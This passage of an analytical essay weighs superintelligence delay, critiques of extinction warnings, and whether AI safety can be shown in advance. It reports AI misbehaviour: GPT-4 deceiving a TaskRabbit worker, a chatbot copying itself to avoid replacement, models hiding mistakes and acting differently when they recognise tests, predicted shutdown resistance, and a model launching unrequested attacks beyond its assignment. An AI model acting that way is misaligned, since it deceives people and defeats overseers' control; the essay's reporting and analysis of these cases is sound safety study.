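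Delay could also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, observes that a safe superintelligence might protect humanity from engineered diseases and other future technologies. If such dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the break-even point rises from 0.75 to about 0.85 points. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined, and otherwise tends to increase it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) makes a similar comparison and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Binder was disturbed to find that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

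### Counting future people

All these figures ignore people who do not yet exist. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, included them and reached a very different conclusion. He estimated that a civilization spread across our group of galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, though, a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

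His 2026 paper only partly reverses his earlier position. He had already written in the 2003 paper that someone concerned only with existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against that of dying of old age before help arrived. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his 2014 book, also notes that this perspective favors speed.

Bostrom counted only existing people because he wanted to study one part of morality at a time. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that this perspective is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He regards it as one of several perspectives that a reasonable person might consider. He adds that governments in practice spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. His critics answer that existing people care about what happens after their deaths,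 so a calculation that leaves out the survival of humanity does not represent even those people's interests.

The critics are right that the answer depends mostly on the choice of perspective, even without the enormous numbers of 2003. For someone who thinks the loss of humanity's future would be as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, the break-even point halves to about 0.38 percentage points. For someone who thinks it would be nine times as bad, the break-even point falls to a tenth of its original value, or 0.075 percentage points. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that second person should keep waiting until the risk is below 1%.

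Some opponents of delay reject this way of thinking altogether. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that people who rely on *Astronomical Waste* exempt AI from the standard tools governments use for other policies, from housing to medicine. The objection is reasonable when applied to claims about billions of years of galactic settlement. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis would still count 8 billion deaths, and on that basis alone, a year's delay that reduced the risk by two percentage points would be well worth it.

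### Medicine, growth and the Sanders–Casar bill

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the Sanders–Casar bill as soon as its sponsors announced it. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity, and lower costs for American families. It adds that safety research should proceed alongside development. ITIF also fears that a ban would give China an advantage.

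ITIF says AI's benefits are "already tangible" while its dire risks remain speculative. But those benefits come from existing AI. The benefits a ban would postpone depend on predictions about future AI, just as the risks do. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI. A stronger objection is that this pause might delay useful medical tools that are far from superintelligent.

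Growth raises the same problem as medicine. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also give them more dangerous technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs these effects using forecasts from specialists and superforecasters. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 143 times as high as the superforecasters' do. Under either group's forecasts, deaths short of extinction would not outweigh the benefits of faster science, so whether it does more good than harm depends mainly on which group is right about extinction. The paper favors the superforecasters' forecasts, but many readers who agree with the specialists would refuse to risk humanity's future for higher incomes and better health.

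### Stockpiled hardware and other problems with pauses

A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If a law limited only the training of large models, companies could keep making better chips and researchers could keep finding better algorithms. When the law expired, developers could use all these improvements at once. Writers on AI call this build-up of unused capacity an overhang. Bostrom fears that the resulting jump would be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems.

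If a training pause lasted three years and algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as they have recently, they would be 27 times as efficient by the end. The first new training run could then bring as large a gain as the best models have recently made in almost a year and a half, and better chips would add to the jump. This estimate is probably too high, because researchers need large experiments to improve their algorithms, and chip makers would invest less if fewer companies were training large models. AI would still be less advanced after the pause than if there had been no pause. The danger is that people would have to cope with several changes at once.

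The objection is therefore a better argument against a carelessly designed pause than against pauses in general. A government could restrict the stockpiling of AI chips, or lift the limit on training in small steps. Restricting stockpiling would need more intrusive enforcement, and Bostrom worries that a strong enough system of control might make the world more totalitarian. He also imagines a pause lasting until someone can build superintelligence on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could govern it. Miotti also expects hardware requirements to fall, but takes this as a reason to ban superintelligence soon.

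A pause also carries political risks. An exemption for national security could move research from companies to the military. A ban that politicians describe as brief could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who always means to enter the cold water a moment later. A committee of healthy middle-aged officials might likewise always prefer to wait a little longer. He thinks a rule that allowed AGI once it met safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that precise enough standards could be difficult to write.

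### Narrower AI and consent

The case against delay is much weaker if people can get many of the same benefits without superintelligence. A system that designs drugs does not need to outperform everyone at persuasion and military planning. If narrower AI could prevent half the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the break-even point would fall by half. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that Bostrom treats advances in biotechnology as a side issue and does not estimate how likely they are to extend life over the next few decades.

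Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that deaths from aging would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would now. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people. That is plausible, but cures discovered by a superintelligence would face many of the same obstacles. Supporters of delay still have to show that regulators could let useful narrow systems keep improving under a ban.

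The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for this in *Full speed ahead!* and wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. No survey supports either his guess or Bostrom's opposite assumption.

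Opponents of delay can reply that the dying have not consented to wait. The dying have a strong claim, and a majority vote by younger and healthier people does not answer it. But a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades, while a delay would fail to save people from diseases they already have or will get. Most people think killing is worse than failing to save. For anyone who thinks it is twice as bad, the break-even point halves again.

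### Precaution

Humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction, though delay still harms people who die before a cure arrives. A better argument for delay is that people who wait can still launch later, when they know more. One of Bostrom's models supports this argument by letting developers test a system repeatedly and launch sooner if it passes. In a scenario with AGI five years away and fairly steady safety progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the risk at launch from about 15% to 11.5%. Basing the launch decision on test results works better than fixing a date in advance, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

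The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for such choices. Its mild form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger form, which a group of scientists and campaigners adopted at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Russell wants to treat superintelligence in much the same way.

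The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. A regulator who demands more tests of a new drug protects some patients from side effects and lets others die waiting. A rule against every action that might cause serious harm would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. People usually miss this because they notice the dangers of something new more readily than the dangers they are used to. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day are a familiar danger that is easy to overlook.

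Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. When the worst outcome is terrible enough and nobody can assign it a reliable probability, he thinks it can be sensible to choose the option with the least bad worst case, as long as this doesn't mean sacrificing too much. Superintelligence seems to fit, because informed people's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe this century range from about 0.1% to 20% or more, and the worst outcome of a launch is extinction. A few years of delay could also lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths a year, but only if developers would otherwise have built superintelligence in that time, made it safe, and used it to cure people everywhere. Even then, deaths at the present rate would take more than a century to equal the number that extinction would cause at once.

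Sunstein's exception supports a temporary precaution much better than a permanent one. A permanent ban could deprive everyone alive today of the chance of a far longer life, and humanity might still die out from some other cause during the ban. People who rely on the exception should therefore also want governments to fund safety research, which can shorten the wait, and narrower medical AI, which can reduce the number of people who die during it.

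## The view that the warnings themselves do harm

Some critics think that talk of extinction does harm even if it never leads to a ban or a delay. They believe it draws attention away from people whom AI already hurts, advertises the companies that build AI, or helps those companies get rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Others compare the warnings to prophecy, because nobody can test them in advance. Some of these critics want much stricter regulation of AI, and others want hardly any.

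### Distraction

The charge of distraction comes mainly from researchers who study what AI does to workers and minorities. They include Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute; Alex Hanna, the institute's director of research; and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They add that management software cheats workers of wages, and that contractors do repetitive and often traumatic work labeling data for AI companies. In their view these harms, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity", are the real threat, and corporate research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary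 scenarios". The journal Nature took the same side in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as saying that fearmongering about existential risks is "not constructive".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, that tested whether frightening headlines distract readers. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the tone would not vary with the topic. Participants then rated how capable AI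 was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The earlier figures for capability come from the first experiment, and those for likelihood and impact come from the second.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
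| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some false positives. After they corrected for this, only three figures in the table remained statistically significant: both in the top row and the +0.18. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. People in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

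This is good evidence against the idea that alarming news makes ordinary readers stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs, but it is weak evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can worry more about everything at once, while a legislature has limited days in session, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a newspaper has one front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation and cites other researchers who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure well-documented harms. Reading five headlines once may also affect people differently from years of coverage.

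*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds little support for the charge that the warnings distract legislators from AI's present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The paper also cites findings that organizations working on AI ethics kept their funding and that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the legislative record is public and can be checked.

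That record does not fully clear the companies. Elon Musk has warned since 2014 that AI developers are "summoning the demon", yet his company xAI sued Colorado in 2026 over its law against algorithmic discrimination. His warnings did not cause the lawsuit, and xAI would have had the same commercial reasons to sue without them. But Gebru and her colleagues are right that a company can sound responsible about future dangers while fighting rules on present ones.

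Some critics object that the warnings overlook people who are already suffering. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North set the terms of the debate, and that the disinformation Kenya has already suffered matters more to Kenyans than a hypothetical AI takeover. It also cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though the committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and that nobody has early-warning indicators for them.

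The two concerns compete more over some rules than others. Deadlines for reporting incidents and access for outside inspectors would help with both. Removing biased material from training data would do little to prevent loss of control, and limiting training runs would not help someone wrongly identified as a suspect by a facial-recognition program. Campaigners who care about extinction may have reasons of their own to choose rules that help with both. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively.

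### Marketing

When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also tells people that the product works well enough to be dangerous. According to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Bender and Hanna make a version of this argument in their book *The AI Con*. They call predictions of doom an especially clever kind of hype, because the predictions imply that AI has extraordinary abilities and that its makers are the heroes who can save us from it.

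The best evidence for the charge is how companies and others have told certain stories. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its safety report described how the model had hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and had told him it was a person with poor eyesight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the report left out how much people had helped. The testers had told the model to hire someone, given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then retold the story on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people.

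Geoffrey Hinton has told audiences about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Quanta Magazine traces the story to an experiment in which testers had ordered the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and given it a message explaining how the copying could work. Such experiments show that a model may deceive people or evade replacement to pursue a goal someone has given it, but not that it wants to survive for its own sake. They still matter for safety, since users can give reckless instructions too. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who rejects most of the case for existential risk, told Quanta Magazine that systems that are only playing a role could still have catastrophic effects if they had access to people's bank accounts.

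What developers did in 2026 is harder to explain as marketing. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, and OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a finished model. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have issued the warnings and sold the product anyway. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that this helped prompt the British government to study what losing American models would cost. Whatever the reasons for the order, it shows that a company risks losing foreign sales if officials come to regard its product as dangerous.

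These costs do not completely refute the theory, because a delay that costs a company money now can still improve its reputation with the banks and governments it hopes to sell to later. Withholding Mythos brought Anthropic enormous publicity, and American officials reportedly urged Wall Street banks to test the model. By August, according to Kahn, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, though demand for its coding tools explains part of that growth.

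Some people in the industry doubt that fear sells, and if they are right, the warnings are poor advertising. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centers. Amodei replied that people distrust companies and governments for much older reasons, and that actually curing cancer would win them back better than a marketing campaign. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's positive message would win.

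The warnings may also contribute to violence. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, replied that Altman had used such rhetoric himself for a decade. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and when he had no AI product to advertise, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. People who believe such a warning should still give it, but the risk of violence is a reason to state its uncertainty accurately and to point frightened people toward lawful ways to act.

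### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". The theory is that frightened legislators pass rules so expensive that only the largest companies can comply, and start-ups and developers of open models have to give up. The economics are plausible, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for every company. A $1 million safety audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $10 million, but only 0.2% for one earning $500 million.

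If the theory were right, the leading companies should favor strict laws that also cover their small competitors, but mostly they have not. According to Platformer, OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 and for a weaker European AI Act. Anthropic supported SB 1047 hesitantly, and only after amendments it had helped to shape. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei as saying that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain.

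In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules. The law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) says that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups. He had told the broadcaster KQED that he did not want the company even to be accused of stifling competition (*SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

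Illinois's SB 315 has the same revenue threshold and adds outside audits. The state senate passed it 52 to 5 in May 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor. The law firm Akerman estimates that the bill would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, but the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, still objected. In *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Schweikert (2026) reports that the coalition fears the definition of a frontier model could expand to include companies that adapt other people's models, and that $500 million will soon be an ordinary revenue for an AI company. The second point is fair, since Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. A company earning $100 million and growing that fast would cross the threshold in a little over seven months, but by then it could easily afford the audit.

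The companies' behavior better fits a milder kind of capture, in which an industry supports weak rules to avoid stronger ones. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, so the law's supporters had to change little. OpenAI backed another Illinois bill that would protect a developer from liability for serious harm if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI accountability, told Schweikert that modest laws like SB 315 could either lead to stronger ones or lock in a low standard. Anyone who wants real preconditions for superintelligence should worry more about the second possibility than about rules that are too strict for start-ups.

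The stronger kind of capture could still become a problem if governments required approval for every powerful model. Sacks predicts long queues for testing under what he calls "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driver's licenses. A large company can survive a six-month wait that would bankrupt a small one. Revenue exemptions also don't help developers who publish their models' weights if the law demands control over every copy. Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. That shows regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant does not require billions of dollars' worth of chips. As Amodei says, the cost of computing power already concentrates the AI industry, with or without regulation. (Whether enforcing a ban would concentrate power in governments is a separate problem.)

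### The ideological critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object more broadly to the beliefs behind the effort to build AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four look forward to improving or transcending humanity through technology, and the last three are about reasoning better, doing the most good, and giving great weight to the distant future.

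In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They believe the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people produce systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power while using the language of safety "to evade accountability". On this view, those who promise utopia and those who warn of extinction belong to the same movement, because both treat superintelligence as the most important event in history.

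The historical connection to eugenics is real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included a short passage on "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that less intelligent people might have more children, though he thought the process too slow to matter. The critique also explains why several of the people who most feared AGI later founded companies to build it.

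But the origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true. Norbert Wiener's warning that people might be unable to correct a fast machine in time did not come from longtermism, and neither did the observation that training can produce unintended goals. The bundle also groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want to prohibit it. Many who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, such as evangelical leaders and Steve Bannon, would reject transhumanism.

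The critique has more force against particular arguments, such as those that justify a policy by the trillions of people who might live in other galaxies. Those arguments rely on a contested moral theory, and people who make them should admit it. The case for caution does not need that theory, since some delay can be worthwhile even if only people now alive count. The remedy Gebru and Torres propose is close to a prohibition. They urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and not on a machine that is supposed to know everything. The Future of Life Institute, whose fears they dismiss, also wants controllable tools instead of superintelligence.

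### Unfalsifiability

The remaining criticism is that the central claim cannot be tested. If a superintelligence would destroy humanity the first time it escaped control, nobody would be left to report it. Every year without a catastrophe also fits the claim, because believers can always say that the machines are not yet powerful enough. *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in the Washington Post who say that such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

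Scientists can assess the effects of a full-scale nuclear war, though none has ever happened, by studying its parts, such as how cities burn and how soot blocks sunlight. The case for catastrophe from AI can also be divided into parts. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), a critic of the warnings, treats them as a chain running from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and examines each link. Doing so would be pointless if evidence could not bear on any of the links.

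Several of the predictions concern systems much weaker than a superintelligence:

- Training will sometimes produce goals that developers did not intend.
- Models will behave differently when they recognize a test.
- More capable models will more often interfere with correction or shutdown when it would prevent them from finishing a task, even if nobody has told them to value their survival.

The CoinRun experiment supports the first prediction for a simple program, and researchers have found signs that current models can recognize tests. Experts disagree most clearly about the third prediction, which follows from instrumental convergence. Hinton defended that argument to Quanta Magazine, but Mitchell replied that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources.

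In a fair test, researchers would give many models the same ordinary office task without the dramatic instructions, let each one discover that someone will switch it off before it finishes, and count how often the models interfere with the shutdown. Hinton's argument implies that interference should become more common as models become more capable, unless training suppresses it, while Mitchell's view implies no such trend. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant evidence because it happened outside a staged conversation. But a single incident cannot establish a trend, and breaking into a company is different from resisting shutdown.

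Anyone who counts failures as evidence for a theory must also count passes as evidence against it. Suppose you think the theory has a 10% chance of being right, and you expect a model to fail a certain test 80% of the time if the theory is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. A failure should then raise your estimate to about 23%, and a pass should lower it to about 3%. If you keep your estimate at 10% after a pass because you decide the model was only pretending, you should not have raised it after a failure either. Yudkowsky and Soares are open to this objection because they expect a dangerous system to hide its aims until it can win. They may be right, but then good behavior from the strongest systems would be little evidence of safety, and critics can reasonably complain that no observation at that stage would reassure them.

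The available tests are also fairly weak. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and skeptical forecasters together, the forecasters expected even one of the best questions they found to narrow their disagreement only slightly. But the claim that superintelligence would be safe has the same problem, since nobody has observed a safe superintelligence either. The lack of a decisive test is therefore no reason to assume that superintelligence would be harmless.

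### What motives can show

Who benefits from the warnings and where the ideas came from have no direct bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. The objections that do bear on the danger are Mitchell's doubt that systems will develop a will to survive and the complaint that the theory explains every outcome equally well.

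Motives do matter when people have to take someone's word for a fact. Only Anthropic's staff and the testers it chooses can examine a model it has withheld, so outsiders should be cautious about its claims about that model until independent testers have confirmed them. University researchers can use open models to study whether training reliably produces the intended goals, so outsiders don't have to take Anthropic's word on that question. The same caution applies to people who play down the danger. Baker invests in technology companies, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer was trying to win customers from Anthropic.

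Even someone convinced that the danger is real can use the criticisms about distraction and capture to choose between rules. They are reasons to exempt small companies, to use inspectors whom the industry does not pay, and to make reporting duties cover wrongful arrests as well as escaped agents.

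## Whether safety can be shown before superintelligence exists

The strictest preconditions require developers to show that a superintelligence would be safe before anyone builds one. This requirement may be circular, because people normally learn how a machine behaves by running it, and nobody could run this one until the evidence existed. Dropping the requirement would not solve the problem, because a developer who went ahead might discover that the system was unsafe too late to prevent harm.

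How circular the problem is depends on what the developer has to show. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four arguments a developer could make: that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do otherwise, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Much of the safety case for today's models rests on the first argument. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under Bengio's leadership, concluded that current systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require. These systems are steadily improving in relevant areas, according to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*.

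The case that a superintelligence is safe would have to rest mainly on the argument that it would behave well, which has the least evidence behind it. A superintelligence would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and controls designed by people would be less convincing against a system better than people at finding gaps in them. Relying on AI advisers would require knowing that the advisers are safe. People hope to supply evidence of good behavior by studying weaker systems, proving mathematical guarantees, or advancing in steps small enough to undo.

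### Inferring from weaker systems

Engineers often predict how a large machine will behave from a smaller one. The method depends on a tested theory that connects the two, and it can fail even with one. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual figure was 15 million. Much of the extra energy came from a form of lithium in the fuel that they had assumed would contribute almost nothing. The physicists had good equations and data from earlier explosions, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model's goals change as it becomes more capable.

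Showing that a model is highly reliable also takes many tests. If a model passes a number of independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about three divided by that number. A thousand clean tests therefore support a rate below 0.3%, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million. These figures assume that the tests resemble the situations the model will meet later. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, so the company relies on more limited tests and observations without knowing how well they generalize.

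A further problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI for deception, published an experiment in training models not to act covertly, for example by hiding a mistake from the user. The training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. But the trained models' reasoning also more often included statements that they were probably being tested. Removing these statements made covert actions more common, and inserting them made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

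Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models respected warnings less often in a test than in real use. This runs against the worry that models behave well only when someone is watching. The study compared the test with similar situations in the anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' success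 rates were between 10 and 37 percentage points lower in the test.

A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have affected its success more than its awareness of being tested. Agents that correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 23% of the time. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted their success substantially, in opposite directions.

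The agents did better in real use than in the tests, which is good news, though the test situations only approximately matched the real ones. But a score can mislead in either direction if it partly measures how well a model guesses the examiner's purpose. OpenAI adds that models with better scores still tended to behave better in practice, so the tests are useful for ranking models. A ranking is not enough for a precondition, because the safest of several models may still be too dangerous.

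Developers can make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes having a new model continue anonymized conversations that people had with an earlier one, so developers can estimate the new model's failures before release. To see whether outsiders could do something similar, OpenAI had five models write new replies in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It then compared how often 19 kinds of bad behavior appeared in those replies with its best estimates of how often they occur in real use.

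This method can be shown to be wrong, which is a strength, but it relies on the next model's users making roughly the same requests as the last model's users. The situations that matter most with a superintelligence would be ones no earlier model could have reached, such as having a real opportunity to take control, so there are no old conversations of that kind to replay.

### Theoretical guarantees

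A mathematical proof could let a developer establish that a system is safe before running it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include Bengio and Russell, describes what such a proof would need: a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system will meet the specification in the modeled world.

Proofs of this kind exist for ordinary software. In 2009 Australian researchers completed one for seL4, the core of an operating system, showing that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. A language model is much harder to verify because it consists of billions of numbers that no engineer chose. "Do not harm humanity" is also much harder to specify than how a computer should manage its memory.

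The proof would apply only to the world its mathematics describes. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor behaves as its makers describe. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most modern computers that could expose private data even when the software contained no error. The seL4 proof was still mathematically correct, but its assumption about the processor was false on many machines. A proof about superintelligence would need assumptions about people, economies and future inventions as well as processors.

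Some critics cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result implying that no single procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because developers can restrict themselves to programs they know how to check, as the designers of seL4 did.

A more promising idea is to ask for proofs about what a powerful system produces. The system could write software along with a proof that the software is secure, and a simple, trusted program could check the proof. People might then use the software without having to trust the system that wrote it. This would work well for some software and mathematics, but much less well for a business strategy or a new medicine, whose effects depend on too many things that nobody can write down. The proofs also wouldn't stop the system from acting in other ways.

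People who rely on a theoretical argument that falls short of proof have to understand it. Barrett and colleagues find that as uncertainty rises, the evidence in a safety case shifts from direct measurement toward theory. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to write safety documents, which may look coherent even if no person understands the system. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists verification and the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its research priorities, so it evidently treats both as unsolved.

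### Small, reversible steps

Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in 1942 by withdrawing a control rod a little at a time. Before each move, Fermi calculated how far the neutron count should rise, and the team continued only after the count leveled off as he expected. AI developers could proceed similarly, making each model slightly more capable than the last, studying it, and going back if something looked wrong. They would then only have to extrapolate from each model to a slightly more capable one.

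Fermi had two advantages that AI developers lack. He could predict from theory roughly where the reaction would begin to sustain itself, and near that point it grew slowly enough for someone to stop it. Nobody knows at what level of capability a model could escape human control, and a step that a developer believes is small might change the model's behavior a great deal. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's protections against cyber misuse turned off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

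Some steps are also hard to reverse. A company that withdraws a model from sale still can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. Many fairly safe steps can also add up to a large risk. If each of 30 model generations carried a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, the total chance would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

Automating AI research makes the method harder to use. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that AI that speeds up AI research could advance faster than people can measure its abilities, assess the risks and test safeguards. Each generation would also do more to shape the next. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish such research from routine development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A rule requiring small steps depends on the answer, because a developer could take one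 small step itself and then leave an AI to take many more.

### What happened in 2026

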